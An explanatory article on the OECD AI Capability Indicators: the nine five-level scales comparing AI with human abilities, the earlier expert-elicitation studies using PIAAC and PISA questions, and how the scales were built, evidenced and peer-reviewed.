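# The OECD AI Capability Indicators: comparing machine and human abilities

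## What are the OECD AI Capability Indicators, and why were they made?

The OECD AI Capability Indicators are nine scales that describe how close artificial intelligence (AI) has come to human abilities. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers tasks that computers have done for years, such as keyword web search. An AI system at level 5 would reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, published the scales on 3 June 2025 in the report *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators*. The OECD's expert group placed the most advanced AI of November 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale.

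The nine domains are language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking) and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation (handling physical objects); and robotic intelligence. The OECD uses "capability" for what AI can do and "ability" for what people can do. A level on the language scale therefore describes an AI capability, measured against human ability.

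### An education project and its beta version

The scales come from AI and the Future of Skills (AIFS), a project at the OECD's Centre for Educational Research and Innovation, where Stuart Elliott leads the team. According to the OECD's project page, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, the project addresses two questions: which human capabilities will AI and robotics be unable to reproduce over the next few decades, and what education and training would let most people develop them? The indicators therefore began as a tool for people who plan schooling and labour policy, which helps explain why they are five-step scales written in plain prose. Such scales would be of little use to an engineer choosing between two AI models.

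The work took five years. By the OECD's count, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the accompanying technical report and another 25 reviewed them; most were computer scientists or psychologists. The German labour ministry supports the wider OECD programme that includes the project.

The OECD calls the current version of the indicators a beta, meaning, much as in software, that people can try it while the OECD is still working on it. The OECD wants AI researchers to supply and criticise the evidence behind the ratings, and policy makers to report whether they can use the scales. It plans to release a first full version once it has incorporated this feedback and settled on a procedure for updates. The OECD acknowledges, for instance, that a few scales compare AI with an average person and others with an expert, and it wants to make this consistent, or at least deliberate. It also concedes that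 many researchers may disagree with where it placed the 2024 systems on the scales.

The scales went through a structured peer review in late 2024, and the AIFS team considers the ratings good enough for pilot studies. The team planned a first update for early 2026, but the project's page lists publications up to 26 May 2026 without a revised edition, so the beta was still the only version at that point.

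### The trouble with benchmark scores

Developers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, often with an answer key, used to score and compare AI systems. In *From PISA to AI*, an OECD blog post about the release, the AIFS team gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.893 on it. o1 is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text, which enables them to interpret and produce language. The team says no one really knows what a minister of education should conclude from o1's score, including whether it means AI is ready for use throughout the economy.

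Comparing AI with people on tests is of limited help in judging what AI can do. The OECD has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years in the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), and the team notes that ChatGPT outperforms most students on tests of this sort. This doesn't show whether AI could control a rowdy class, put a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract. Exam questions sample a student's knowledge reasonably well because a student who can answer them can usually do a range of other things. That inference is much less reliable for a machine.

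Some AI researchers share this dissatisfaction. The team cites the 2025 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which called for "more rigorous and comprehensive evaluations". It also cites Andrej Karpathy, formerly of OpenAI and Tesla, who spoke of "an evaluation crisis".

The OECD also objects that two existing frameworks, the AI Index and MLCommons (an industry consortium that runs benchmarks), discuss capabilities purely through benchmark results, with no comparison to human abilities. This criticism would be too strong if applied to benchmarking in general, since the OECD's own team mentions a PISA comparison of AI with people. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that nobody had compared AI with the whole range of abilities people use at work, including social and physical abilities, for which there are few tests of any kind.

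The OECD drew four design aims from this.

- **Understandable:** people outside the field should be able to see where AI is strong and where it is weak.
- **Policy relevant:** the scales should bear on education, employment and the economy.
- **Comprehensive:** they should cover all the critical aspects of AI's capabilities, including those that lack good tests.
- **Responsive:** regular updates should keep pace with the technology.

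These aims conflict. To be comprehensive, the OECD had to include domains such as creativity and social interaction, which lack formal assessments, so its experts filled the gaps with their own judgement. To be understandable, it had to combine several abilities into single ratings. The language scale, for example, gives one rating for six dimensions, including the number of languages a system handles, its reasoning and its capacity to learn. The experts gave LLMs a 3 on that scale although they found shortcomings in both their reasoning and their learning. The indicators were also meant to be responsive, but the ratings were already seven months old on the day of publication.

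The OECD also argues that measuring AI against people makes the framework more stable. Human abilities change very slowly, so a framework that refers to them should stay informative for years, while AI systems can quickly overtake a benchmark that has no human baseline. This is true of the top of each scale, but the levels below it follow the history of AI, because the OECD put what AI had already achieved on the lower levels and what remained on the upper ones. If AI progresses in a different order from the one the experts expected, the levels will no longer match its progress. The first edition gave a hint of this on the problem-solving scale, where the OECD's experts found that LLMs could take in problems in everyday language, which belongs to level 3, but that the kinds of problem they handled reliably were closer to level 1.

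Policy makers also hear claims about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The term has several definitions, and the OECD takes it to mean AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. The OECD proposes level 5 on all nine scales as a possible benchmark for AGI. A government could then check a company's announcement against the nine level 5 descriptions without having to interpret test results. This is a modest but sensible use of the scales, provided the ratings are current.

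### Capabilities or tasks

The most important choice in designing the indicators was to describe AI by a handful of capabilities. Labour economists mostly analyse the tasks that make up an occupation instead. They used to ask whether a machine could replace a whole occupation, but began to split occupations into tasks, largely under the influence of a 2003 article by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. A bookkeeper's job, for example, might consist of entering invoices, chasing late payers and explaining the accounts to the owner, and a new technology can take over one of these tasks without taking over the others. Researchers often get their list of tasks from O*NET, a US database that describes about 900 occupations by their tasks, working conditions and required abilities.

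The OECD calls the task approach a major innovation but gives two reasons for not describing AI task by task. First, a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of distinct tasks, and nobody could take in a progress report that long. Second, most tasks require several abilities at once, and a given AI technique may affect each ability differently.

For example, one of a teacher's tasks in O*NET is adapting methods and materials to students' differing needs. The OECD tentatively judges that this takes level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. If AI improved greatly in language but not at all in the other two, a rating of the whole task would miss the progress, because AI would still fail at the task. Rating each capability separately would show that only language had improved, which is also relevant to every other task that involves language.

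One objection to rating AI by ability is that jobs consist of tasks. Employers give AI particular tasks, such as handling invoices or drafting a letter, and a rating of "language, level 3" would not tell a head teacher whether a certain program marks essays fairly. The OECD accepts much of this, describing the indicators as too broad for evaluating specific applications and better suited to spotting larger shifts. Its plan for studying employment also relies on tasks. It intends to ask people who know the jobs which level each occupation or task requires, then use statistical and AI-based methods to extend their answers to the tens of thousands of tasks in O*NET and its European counterpart. It would then calculate the gap between the levels the work requires and those AI has reached.

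The two camps therefore disagree more about when to consider tasks than about whether tasks matter. A task-based researcher judges AI directly against each task and has to do it again whenever AI improves. Under the OECD's plan, the judgement about what a task requires can stand for years, and an improvement in AI changes at most nine ratings. This saves work, but it requires the extra assumption that a system with the required capability levels can do the task.

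This assumption is the weakest point in the case for capabilities, because each rating describes the best AI on that scale, and the best AI differs from scale to scale. LLMs led in language, AlphaZero (a Google program that learned chess and similar games by playing against itself) led in creativity, and older "symbolic" software that applies explicit rules led in problem solving. No single system had the whole profile, whereas a teacher has to be articulate, perceptive and resourceful at the same time. The OECD itself notes that narrow capabilities may not combine easily into a general system. The nine ratings together can therefore overstate what AI can do. They can also understate its effect on work, since employers can change the work to suit it. Robots that handle objects were only at level 2, but the OECD still expects them to affect jobs wherever a factory can standardise the objects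 and the surroundings.

The OECD and others have also pointed out problems with task-based research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, matched millions of conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks for its AI Economic Index, but the OECD objects that this captures only work that people do through a chat window. *How Exposed Are UK Jobs to Generative AI?* (2025), which builds a new index for Britain, criticizes most existing indices for relying on O*NET and treating each occupation as a uniform bundle of tasks, although people with the same job title do different things. *Workers AI exposure across development* (2025) addresses differences between countries by adjusting a US-based measure with workers' own survey answers from 53 countries. The surveys include the OECD's Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), which tests and questions adults much as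 PISA does teenagers.

Both studies respond to the weaknesses of task data by collecting better task data. Their criticism also applies to the OECD, which rates AI without O*NET but needs it to discuss jobs.

### The publications

The indicators are one stage in a longer series, whose forerunner was a 2017 OECD study, *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*.

- **November 2021:** the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* deals with the choice of capabilities to assess and of tests to assess them with.
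- **2023:** the OECD's *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* follows up an earlier pilot study of AI on OECD skills tests. In November came the OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, in which the project tried out three ways of assessing AI, one of them being to ask computer experts how it would do on education tests.
- **3 June 2025:** *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* contains the nine scales and the ratings.
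- **14 November 2025:** the *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* sets out the methods and the evidence.
- **26 May 2026:** in *The OECD AI exposure measure*, the OECD maps the scales to occupations and introduces an AI Capability Gap index, on which a small gap means that current AI is close to what an occupation requires.

The technical report came out five months after the June report, although the June report calls it a companion "released alongside" and gives it the provisional title *Volume 3*. The project's page lists a 243-page volume dated 14 November 2025, which is close to the 245 pages that a library catalogue gives for the technical report. In the abstract, the OECD says the indicators were released on 3 June and describes the volume as a response to first feedback from computer scientists and policy makers. The European Union's digital skills platform carried a notice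 of the volume, last updated on 24 November.

In the notice in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, Bortolaso (2025) counts ten indicators. The tenth is a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the beta release but included in the technical report.

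## How did earlier OECD studies get experts to rate AI?

The OECD had been collecting judgements of AI from computer scientists for eight years when an expert group placed AI on the nine scales in November 2024. It had mostly used tests written for people, asking the experts to estimate whether a computer could answer each question. Running a computer on the tests would have been more direct, but nobody had built a system to take them. Benchmarks were not an adequate substitute. According to *Setting the stage*, a chapter of the OECD's 2023 report on adult skills, they exist mainly in areas where AI researchers are currently working and leave out tasks far too easy or too hard for today's systems.

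### How expert elicitation works

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' judgements where measurements are missing. It usually has six steps.

1. The organisers choose experts whose specialisms together cover the subject.
2. They word the question, with enough detail for everyone to judge the same thing.
3. Each expert gives ratings alone.
4. The organisers show the panel how the ratings turned out, and the experts discuss them.
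5. The experts rate again and may change their minds.
6. The organisers combine the ratings into one result under a fixed rule, such as a majority vote.

According to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, the project team took its procedure from the Delphi method. In a classical Delphi study, experts rate anonymously and independently in at least two rounds, and after each round the organisers tell them the group's average ratings. The rounds continue until the experts agree. Anonymity is meant to protect the result from conformity and forceful individuals, while the feedback lets experts learn from each other.

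The OECD tried both of the broad ways to run an expert panel. In what it calls the behavioural approach, a few experts discuss the question and look for a common answer. In the mathematical approach, many experts answer independently and the organisers rely on the numerical results. A chapter by Baret, Révai and colleagues in the second AIFS volume covers these choices, including how many experts a reliable assessment needs.

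Small panels are the most obvious weakness. If experts' errors are independent, the error of their average shrinks with the square root of the number of experts, so an average over 100 experts is about three times as precise as one over 11. A larger panel doesn't reduce errors that all the experts share, such as underrating a technique that none of them has tried. Overconfidence is harder to fix, because people who are wrong are often sure of themselves, and discussion can make a group more confident without making it more accurate. Organisers can ask experts how confident they are in each answer, as the OECD later did, but this only helps if the experts know how unsure they should be.

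Experts may disagree because the field doesn't know the answer, which is useful information. They may also disagree because they read the question differently, and then the average of their ratings doesn't answer any single question. The second problem came up repeatedly in the OECD's studies.

### The pilot of 2016

Stuart Elliott ran the pilot in May 2016 with 11 computer scientists from fields including language processing, computer vision and commonsense reasoning. The test was PIAAC, the OECD's survey of adult skills, which covers literacy, numeracy and problem solving with computers. The experts received the questions in advance, then met for two days to rate whether computers could answer each one, with "Maybe" as one of the options. The majority opinion determined whether a question counted as one a computer could answer.

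PIAAC puts questions and people on the same 500-point scale, divided into levels from "below Level 1" to Level 5. Someone in the middle of a level answers about 67% of the questions at that level correctly. An adult in the middle of Level 2 answers 92% of Level 1 questions correctly and 26% of Level 3 questions. (These levels are unrelated to the five levels of the AI Capability Indicators.) The shared scale let the OECD use the questions experts thought AI could answer to describe which adults AI resembled.

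In 2016 AI performed like adults at Level 2 in all three skills. More than half of adults in the participating OECD countries scored at that level or below. The foreword to the OECD's *Computers and the Future of Skill Demand*, the 2017 report on the pilot, says that two-thirds of workers used these skills at a proficiency that computers could match. *Can computers perform workplace tasks better than people?*, by the charity Education and Employers, reports that 13% of workers used the skills every day at a higher proficiency than computers.

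No computer took the test in this study. The pilot showed that most of its 11 experts expected AI to outperform the majority of people on basic information processing. In the foreword to the OECD's first AIFS volume, however, Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills, wrote that the pilot had shown AI actually outperforming them.

Another problem, which the experts themselves raised, was that tests for people assume abilities that nearly everyone has but machines may lack. One PIAAC numeracy question involves counting bottles in a picture. This is easy for adults, and the counting is also easy for a machine, but the experts gave AI their lowest rating because the packaging hid many of the bottles, which made the question a test of object recognition. The pilot's two-day format also left too little time for discussion. An expert could mention a relevant research article,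 but the group could not work out what the technique in it could do.

### The repeat of 2021 and 2022

For the follow-up, the AIFS team kept six of the original experts and recruited five others, mostly on the first group's recommendation. This is a common way to fill a panel, but people tend to recommend colleagues whose views they already know.

The procedure in December 2021 was closer to the Delphi method. The experts received the test a week early and then had two weeks to rate 113 questions online, 57 in literacy and 56 in numeracy. Ten days later they met online for four hours. Each had a sheet showing their own ratings next to the group's averages, and they mainly discussed the questions they disagreed on most. Unlike participants in a strict Delphi study, they could write to each other throughout, because only one or two of them might know of a system that could do a particular task.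 After the meeting, they could change their ratings.

For every question, the OECD asked experts how confident they were that AI could do the task. They answered on a scale from 0% (a definite No) to 100% (a definite Yes) in steps of 25 points, with 50% labelled "Maybe". They could also say they didn't know. An answer of 25% meant the expert thought AI probably couldn't do the task, not that it would succeed a quarter of the time.

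The experts also had to decide what "AI" referred to. Their instructions were to consider techniques already covered in the research literature, and to imagine a team with one year and USD 1 million to adapt those techniques to PIAAC. They were to imagine two systems, one for all the literacy questions and one for all the numeracy questions.

The AIFS team calculated the result in three ways. In the simplest, the team counted 0% and 25% as No, counted 75% and 100% as Yes, and ignored other answers. If more than half of the remaining experts said Yes, the team counted AI as able to answer the question. The score was the share of Yes questions among those with a majority either way. The second version counted 75% as three-quarters of a Yes and 25% as three-quarters of a No. The third used the same weights and also counted each Maybe as half a Yes.

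The choice of counting rule matters when the vote is close. If five experts choose 75% and four choose 0%, the simple count gives Yes a majority of five to four. With the weights, Yes has 3.75 of nine votes and No has 4, so neither reaches half and the question drops out of the calculation. In numeracy, 53 of the 56 questions had a majority under the simple count, but only 42 did with the weights.

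The table gives the results of the simple count, mainly from the OECD's 2023 report *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education*. The adult column shows the average adult's chance of correctly answering questions at each difficulty level.

| Difficulty of question | Literacy: AI, 2016 | Literacy: AI, 2021 | Literacy: average adult | Numeracy: AI, 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
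| Level 1 and below | 100% | 100% | 90% | 67% |
| Level 2 | 71% | 93% | 68% | 75% |
| Level 3 | 48% | 68% | 43% | 63% |
| Level 4 and above | 20% | 70% | 20% | 40% |
| All questions | 55% | 80% | 50% | 66% |

In literacy, the experts placed AI at about the level of Level 3 adults, and 90% of adults in OECD countries score at that level or below. The rise from 55% to 80% in five years fits the arrival of large pre-trained language models in 2018. The experts often had GPT-3 in mind, the OpenAI model from which ChatGPT descends. On average, 78% of the experts whose answers counted agreed with the majority on a question. Requiring a two-thirds majority left 48 of the 57 questions and barely changed the result. Individual experts still differed a lot. Under the simple count, the most pessimistic thought AI could answer 46% of the questions, and the most optimistic thought it could answer all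 of them.

The percentages for the hardest questions could easily change because there were so few of these questions. In literacy, the 70% at Level 4 and above is seven questions out of ten. Under the two-thirds rule, it becomes 86%, or six out of seven. The numeracy figure of 40% is two out of five.

The experts disagreed widely about numeracy. The average majority was 62%, and the margin on a question was often one vote. Only 18 of the 56 questions reached a two-thirds majority, and only three did when votes were weighted by certainty. Five of the experts gave AI averages of 20% or less and four gave it 80% or more, so few of them held a view close to the overall result of 66%.

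The experts' ratings suggested that AI's numeracy had declined since 2016, which the OECD itself calls implausible. It suspects that the 2016 panel, which had little research to go on, overrated AI. The OECD also used the ratings to estimate the share of workers who do numeracy tasks daily at a proficiency no higher than AI's. The estimate is 27% if AI is rated at Level 2 and 44% if it is rated at Level 3.

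The numeracy ratings also show why self-reported certainty is a poor guide. The experts chose Maybe or "Don't know" for 12% of their numeracy ratings and 20% of their literacy ratings, even though they disagreed more about numeracy. On the hardest numeracy questions, the share fell to 8%. They could be this sure and still contradict each other largely because they were, in effect, answering different questions.

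### One general system or many narrow ones

The experts disagreed mainly about how general a system they should imagine. Some pictured a system for each question or type of question, with plenty of similar examples to train on. Others pictured a single system that could handle the whole test and comparable tasks outside it. The instructions asked for one system per domain but did not make clear how general it had to be. The experts who imagined general systems gave lower ratings because the field lacked such systems.

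One numeracy question shows a salesperson's logbook and asks how much money she should get back for her last trip. The answer requires multiplying the miles by a rate and adding a fixed daily amount. One group of experts rated AI highly, saying that developers could train an existing question-answering system on similar tables. The other group had the same facts about the technology and accepted this, but rated AI low because they doubted that anyone could build a single system that solved this question and all the others.

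The experts had a similar but milder dispute over literacy. Some questions may need only "shallow" processing, in which a program picks the passage that most resembles the wording of the question. Experts who thought this was enough gave higher ratings than those who thought a literacy system should interpret what the text means. The group split evenly over a question that used two bar charts and asked for two countries whose values lay within a certain range. Optimists said that a system could learn to do this within the hypothetical budget if it had enough similar charts to learn from. Pessimists replied that no system could yet answer arithmetic questions in everyday language while also reading charts and images, and that a year and USD 1 million would not produce one.

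The experts also disagreed about funding. According to the OECD, the optimists said that more than USD 10 million would be enough for AI to master the literacy test. The pessimists thought the size of the budget did not matter, because a general literacy system needed scientific breakthroughs.

The experts then discussed how to build the numeracy system, and their proposals matched their ratings. An optimist suggested training a separate program for each question type, with another program to route questions to the right one. This was feasible in 2021, but the system would be "brittle", meaning that a small change in the tasks could make it fail. An expert with middling ratings suggested combining components for language, images, analogy and problem solving. Some of the pessimists favoured one multimodal system (one that handles several kinds of input, such as text and pictures) that would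 learn many kinds of task together. They considered this the best route to generality, though it wasn't ready yet.

The ratings therefore overstated the disagreement between the two camps. Both accepted that a collection of narrow programs could pass the test and that a machine with general mathematical ability was out of reach at the time. They also agreed that narrow programs built only for PIAAC would have no practical use. The OECD calls this quantitative disagreement with qualitative agreement.

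To improve the instructions, the team added a fuller description of the skills that PIAAC measures and nine sample questions, and asked the experts to describe the system they had in mind before rating it. In September 2022, four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning rated the numeracy questions using the new instructions. They found the task clear, and the variety of questions no longer troubled them. But one gave mostly positive ratings, one gave very negative ones, and two were in between.

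This time the ratings differed because of the imagined year of development. In the nine months since the first round, researchers had produced several language models for quantitative problems, including Google's Minerva. Three of the four specialists reasoned that a team starting now would succeed within the year. The fourth rated existing techniques, which couldn't yet pass, though he too expected AI to pass within a year. Their ratings looked like opposites even though they had almost the same view of the field. The OECD concluded that a future study should shorten the development period.

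None of the original 11 experts changed a rating after the discussion, although the second rating is meant to bring a Delphi panel closer to agreement. If they had disagreed about facts, one would expect a four-hour meeting to change at least one rating. The result is less surprising if they disagreed about what they were rating, although by then they may also have been tired of a survey with 113 questions.

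### The forecasts for 2026

In both studies the experts also predicted how AI would do in future. In 2016 they looked ten years ahead. In the follow-up they looked five years ahead, because researchers regularly have to estimate their own progress over three to five years when they apply for grants. The experts rated every question again for 2026, and most expected AI to be able to answer all of the literacy and numeracy questions by then.

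The experts' forecasts are easier to compare with later AI results for text than for pictures. They made most of them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The OECD reports that the largest version of GPT-3 averaged 44% on 57 education tests, from elementary to university level. OpenAI's o1 later scored about twice as high on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to those tests. By the spring of 2023, GPT-4 did well in undergraduate mathematics but often failed at graduate level, and the everyday sums in PIAAC are far easier than either.

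This evidence supports the forecast for literacy and for the arithmetic in the numeracy test. It is weaker for questions where the difficulty lies in reading a chart, a map or a photograph of wrapped bottles. Settling the matter would require running a 2026 model on the 113 questions, including the pictures. Even a perfect score would not show whether the experts who had imagined a general system were right to give lower ratings, since a model may pass this test and still fail on slightly different tasks.

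If the experts' forecast was right, AI would pass the OECD's test in full within five years, and the OECD could then no longer use the test to track further progress, at least at the top end.

### Science questions, occupational exams and a test of GPT

The AIFS team tried other ways of asking. In 2022 it switched from tests for adults to a test for 15-year-olds, using 20 published science questions from PISA. Twelve experts from the earlier work rated the questions first, and then a much larger group rated them online, with incentives to take part. This was the mathematical approach, in which many separate judgements should cancel out random errors. The OECD summarises the result as 61% confidence that AI could solve the questions. This figure isn't comparable with the 80% for literacy, because the 80% is the share of questions that AI would get right and the 61% is an average degree of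 belief. For example, a panel that was 61% sure about every question would have voted Yes on all of them, giving a share of 100%.

To cover workplace skills, the team used 13 tasks from certification and licensing exams in fields such as nursing and product design. Unlike a reading question, such a task usually requires several abilities at once. A nurse who changes a dressing has to see the state of the wound, handle the material and reassure the patient. If an expert says that a machine can't do this, the answer doesn't show which of these abilities the machine lacks.

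The experts rated AI and robots on each whole task and on its parts, which the team sorted by broad capability and by complexity. Because the ratings of whole tasks explained too little, the researchers added another round in which the experts rated the capabilities directly on scales. This made the occupational study the closest forerunner of the indicators, even though it started from jobs.

Experts can also rate skills without a test. For a 2022 OECD working paper, Julie Lassébie and Glenda Quintini surveyed AI experts about how far technology could automate roughly 100 skills and abilities, then linked the answers to occupations through O*NET. Such a survey can cover far more than literacy and numeracy, but an expert learns much less about the required performance from a word such as "negotiation" than from a PIAAC question.

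Estimates of automation risk can vary widely depending on what experts rate. In the most widely cited study of automation, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne used expert ratings of 70 occupations to estimate the risk for more than 600 others, and concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk. Two studies with OECD support refined the method and looked at individual jobs instead of whole occupations. Their estimates were 9% across 21 countries and 14% across 32. The studies covered different countries, so the comparison isn't exact, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

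Large language models made it possible to skip the experts for some tests. Because a chatbot accepts almost any written question, the imaginary team with USD 1 million was no longer necessary. In March 2023 the OECD announced a conference session, *ChatGPT, PISA and the Future of Education* (2023), to present ChatGPT's first results on PISA. The OECD said the results raised the prospect of AI soon reproducing the capabilities by which countries judge their schools. In July it published an eight-page paper comparing GPT with 15-year-old students. Direct testing can be flawed, however, because PISA releases some of its questions, and a model's training text may have included them with the answers.

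### From test questions to scales

In the foreword to the second volume, the OECD accepts that expert judgement alone is not enough, because experts struggle to agree, particularly in new domains. It decided to build a set of indicators from both expert judgement and direct measures of AI. The same volume already includes a sketch of a scale of AI performance levels.

This was a change of plan. In 2021 the OECD had described the project as a first step towards a "PISA for AI", and it planned a battery of tests: PIAAC and PISA for general skills, vocational exams for occupations, and tests from research on animals and small children for basic abilities such as remembering where things are. The battery would have given the experts precise questions, but each test would have repeated the pilot's difficulties, with a new panel, hundreds of questions and another dispute about what AI system the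 experts should imagine.

The trials also support using scales, although the OECD does not put it quite this way. The experts kept disagreeing over whether to assume that a machine that can answer a test question can also handle similar tasks. A written description of a level can state how wide a range of situations a system must handle, which makes generality part of what the experts rate. Descriptions can also cover domains that have no good test, such as social interaction, and levels beyond what AI can currently do.

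The scales are less precise than test questions. Two experts who read a description of a level of problem solving may have different tasks in mind without noticing, whereas the logbook question at least told them which sum the salesperson needed. The scales also still relied on the judgement of a small panel, but at an earlier stage, since specialists had to decide what the levels were before anyone could say which one AI had reached.

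## How were the scales built, and how is a rating reached?

AIFS held its first expert workshop, on skills and tests, in October 2020. The OECD then planned pilot studies for 2021, a systematic assessment of AI across the full range of capabilities for 2022 and 2023, and an analysis of the consequences for work and education for 2024. The assessment took longer than planned, and the experts did not finish rating AI on the nine scales until November 2024.

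### Domains and authors

According to the OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, the methods chapter of the June 2025 report, the team drew a small set of core abilities from human psychology, such as reasoning, language, social interaction and psychomotor skills (movements guided by the senses). The nine domains overlap. The social interaction scale includes aspects of language, problem solving and having a body, and the OECD defines robotic intelligence as requiring a machine to coordinate nearly all the other abilities. An advance in language could therefore raise several ratings and be counted more than once in an average of the nine. The OECD intends to address the overlaps in a later version.

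A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts worked with the OECD to develop the indicators. The technical report's chapters had 32 authors, the same number of people who signed the nine scales, and 25 researchers took part in the peer review. The OECD also thanks 33 people for developing the indicators and another 33 for reviews or advice, so some of the second group presumably advised outside the formal review.

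The number of authors varied widely by scale. Social interaction had 14 of the 32, while Christian Lebiere was the only author of the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, and Elena Messina was the only author of the one for manipulation. In the earlier PIAAC studies, 11 experts each rated every question separately, but the June report describes no such rounds. A small team defined the levels, collected the evidence and assessed where AI stood. This avoids the earlier problem of panellists unknowingly answering different questions, but it also means that the same people decided what level 3 requires and judged whether AI had reached it.

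The scales are sometimes inconsistent because separate teams wrote them. Hallucination, the tendency of LLMs to produce false statements that sound plausible, disappears at level 5 on the knowledge scale. The language scale does not include critical thinking until level 5, while on the metacognition scale a system can critically evaluate its knowledge at level 3. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the opening chapter of the June report, attributes this to different views of how hard the problem is to fix, and suggests that a later version may have to harmonise the scales.

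### What separates one level from the next

The authors of each scale worked out what makes tasks in their domain difficult, which gave most scales between three and seven dimensions. A level description combines a stage on each dimension with a few typical tasks. On the language scale, for example, one dimension is how a system learns:

1. People write its rules, and it can't go beyond them.
2. Developers have to retrain it to improve it, and may have to change its architecture.
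3. Developers can improve it by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on selected examples.
4. It learns continuously, so that even major new versions need no significant change of architecture.
5. It goes on learning throughout its use, without separate phases of training.

The OECD wanted the levels to mark qualitative differences like these, so that moving from one to the next would mean a breakthrough. A language model would not move up a level just by raising its score on a grammar test from 85% to 95%.

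Being faster or more accurate than people doesn't raise a rating. Software at the bottom levels often beats people on both speed and accuracy, which the OECD calls quantitatively superhuman performance. Programs that plan logistics are superhuman in this sense, but the experts put them at level 2 because they work only in well-defined domains. The scales end at human equivalence. The OECD may later extend them to qualitatively superhuman performance, which means doing things people can't do at any speed.

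José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen took a different approach to the metacognition scale, defining its levels by how much a task demands, without reference to AI or humans. In their example for level 3, a robot comes to a door with an unfamiliar kind of handle and has to look up how it works or experiment with it. This approach made it possible to grade individual test questions by level.

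### Evidence, and what fills the gaps

Ideally, every scale would be based on formal tests that give comparable results for people and machines. Such tests don't exist for many domains, so the OECD also used competitions and analyses of individual systems. PISA and PIAAC, which were central to the earlier studies, now serve mainly as inspiration for new AI tests.

| Scale | Authors | Main evidence, according to the OECD |
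|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Benchmarks for half of the roughly 40 types of task in the field |
| Social interaction | 14 | Analysis of well-known systems on seven dimensions |
| Problem solving | 2 | Five to ten benchmarks for each level, human tests that could be adapted, example systems |
| Creativity | 2 | Example systems; no comprehensive benchmark exists |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Three benchmarks, with each question graded by its demands |
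| Knowledge, learning and memory | 1 | Analysis of how systems are designed |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component abilities |
| Manipulation | 1 | 11 benchmark tasks, with no full coverage of levels 4 and 5 |
| Robotic intelligence | 4 | Literature review, workshops and interviews |

The vision scale has some of the most detailed evidence. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead chose 120 applications that performed their own task fairly robustly from a database of more than 600. Half were at level 2, a substantial number were at levels 1 and 3, three were at level 4 and none was at level 5. The researchers also assessed 32 component abilities, such as locating objects and analysing motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT 4o. A third of the components were at level 2, and a few were at level 4 or below level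 1. They concluded from both sets of results that level 3 was the highest level at which some systems performed robustly. ChatGPT's answers probably added little, since they are likely to draw on the same literature, but the 120 applications support the conclusion without them.

Hernández-Orallo and Chen had test results for their scale. They used three sets of questions, which test whether a model can identify the information needed to answer a question, whether it can tell which facts are knowable, and how it handles conflicting evidence. They estimated the metacognitive demand of each question and compared the estimates with how LLMs performed. Since a model may fail a question for reasons unrelated to metacognition, they also ran the comparison on general benchmarks to see whether their questions were sensitive to metacognition in particular.

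Lebiere relied on the design of AI systems instead of their scores, asking what kinds of information a system can store, retrieve and learn. This can settle some questions firmly. For example, a model that doesn't change while people use it can't learn from them in the way that level 4 requires. The method is less suited to systems that combine a fixed model with other software, such as a store of notes, because the system may be able to do things the model alone can't. Lebiere also proposed measures that could supplement his analysis, including how efficiently a system retrieves memories and how accurately it generalises.

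Even where there are plenty of benchmarks, the level that a good score corresponds to can change. Researchers in language processing make their shared tasks harder as AI improves, so a good result this year may correspond to a higher level than one from an earlier year. Anyone updating the ratings would have to check how the test has changed as well as the new score.

Experts judged whether existing tests were relevant and what the results meant, and they supplied estimates where no good tests existed. They made these estimates mostly for the upper levels. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but the upper ones describe abilities that researchers are only beginning to work on or have never measured. The benchmarks for creativity, for example, mostly measure how effective and diverse a system's output is, which covers only the lower part of that scale.

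This was less of a problem in 2024, when all the ratings were at level 2 or 3, than it will be as AI approaches the top levels. It may also bias ratings downwards, since a system has to perform reliably to earn a level, and reliability is hard to demonstrate without a test. The OECD planned to start filling the gaps in 2026 with a monthly survey of AI experts, modelled on the University of Chicago's panel of economists, and a workshop on levels that need new tests. It expected to begin developing the tests in 2027.

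### The peer review

For the peer review in late 2024, the OECD divided 25 reviewers from AI, psychology and education into two groups. Overall reviewers evaluated whether the framework was comprehensive, and domain reviewers assessed individual scales in their own field. The OECD then revised the scales but left some acknowledged limitations, such as the inconsistent human baselines, for a later version.

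The same people defined the levels and assessed AI against them, and the review was the main outside check on their work. Specialists judged whether the scales were sensible, but no second panel rated the same systems independently, which would have shown how often experts who read the same description choose the same level. The PIAAC studies reported how far their experts agreed, whereas the June report's account of the method has no comparable figure.

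### "Most aspects" or "all aspects"

The OECD aims to rate AI at the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably at a given time. In the opening chapter of the June report, the OECD says that a system must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of the capability described at a level, but in the methods chapter it says that AI at a given level can simulate "all aspects of the capability" up to that level.

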